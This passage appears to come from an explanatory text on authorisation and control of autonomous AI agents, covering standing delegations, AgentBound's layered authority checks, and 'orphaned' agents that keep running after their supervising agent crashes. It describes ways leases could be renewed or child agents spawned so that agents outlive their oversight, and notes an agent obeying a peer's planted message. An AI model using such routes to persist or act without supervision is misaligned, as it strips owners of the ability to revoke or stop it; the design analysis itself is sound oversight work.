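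An owner who wants an agent to prepare a report every night won't approve each run, but a permanent credential would still work long after everyone had forgotten about the report. In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026) propose a *standing delegation* for such jobs as part of their AgentBound framework. The job can recur under policies that stay up to date, and the owner can revoke the delegation.

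One sensible design gives the standing delegation no right to act. It only allows the issuing service to issue a grant for tonight's report, lasting perhaps ten minutes, after checking the current policy. If the owner revokes the delegation at noon, tonight's run gets no grant. If the link to the issuing service fails halfway through a run, the agent can use what remains of its ten minutes and then has to stop. The standing delegation stays with the authority plane, so a node that goes silent holds only a short-lived grant.

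AgentBound tests each action against three sources of authority. The delegation determines which resources the agent may use. A signed "constitution" from the owner adds conditions, such as a manager's approval for certain refunds. A contract from the site where the action takes place describes what the action changes and whether anyone can reverse it. AgentBound applies the strictest verdict and enforces all the conditions together, so a manager's approval can't validate a refund that exceeds the delegated amount. Because one refusal overrides any number of favourable verdicts, the same rule would have made the agreement of 700 agents irrelevant.

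Kaul and colleagues assume that the signing keys stay secret, that every evaluation happens before the action, and that a tamper-evident log receives a signed record of each decision. They put the evaluation in a central service, so an agent that lost contact with it would have to stop at once unless the operator had placed a copy nearby. They exclude attacks that plant instructions in a model's input, so if an agent obeyed a peer's message, AgentBound would stop the resulting action only if one of the three authorities forbade it. The four contributions they list cover formal rules, an architecture and a benchmark framework, but no deployment.

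### Orphaned agents

An agent that starts other agents may crash or finish its own part of the job while they are still running, leaving them as *orphaned agents* with no supervisor. This is the software form of link loss. An orphan that gets no reply to a message can't tell whether its parent is busy, unreachable or gone. Unlike a drone, which usually regains contact with its headquarters and has to land when its battery runs low, an orphan may never hear from its parent again and can run for as long as its server does.

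Suppose a parent agent starts a child at 9:00 with a 30-minute lease and crashes at 9:10. If only the parent can renew the lease, the child loses its rights at 9:30. Two shortcuts would defeat this limit. The operator might let a credential service renew the lease of any running agent. The child's rights would then not lapse while it kept running, because the service would check only that it was active, not that anyone still wanted its work. Or the child might be able to start a grandchild with a fresh 30-minute lease, and the chain could continue indefinitely if each new agent did the same before its own lease expired. Attenuation prevents the second, since the grandchild's lease must also end by 9:30.

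An abrupt end can also do damage. If the child is moving customer records from one database to another at 9:30, some records may end up in neither. The grant should therefore include a right to undo unfinished work, just as a drone's grant should include a route home. The child should have this right from the start, so that it gains nothing when its parent disappears.

After 9:30 the child has no rights but is still running. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical work without experiments, Ferreira (2026) distinguishes the two powers needed at this point. Revoking an agent's mandate ends its authority to act for another party, while shutting it down ends its operation. A customer may hold only the first power and have to ask the software's vendor, who holds the second, to shut the agent down.

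Ferreira classifies any agent without a mandate as autonomous and makes its current owner responsible for it. This is useful for an orphan, an agent that has lost its supervisor, because it settles who must answer for what the agent does. But the label does not permit the agent to pursue its own goals, because losing a supervisor gives it no new authority.

How easily an owner can stop an orphan depends on where it runs. During its own incident, AISI was able to terminate every run and isolate the relevant machines within an hour of the alert because it controlled those machines. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, compares agents that one organisation governs alone, agents that several organisations run under shared rules, and agents in open environments with no central authority. With each step, the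 organisation that deployed the agent has less access to the available controls.

In an open environment, an orphan may have started another agent on a stranger's server without its owner knowing. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* leaves open how to recall authority across generations of agents. Expiry still works in this case if the services the agents use enforce it. A bank or a code repository can refuse an expired grant without knowing who started the agent or why it is still running.
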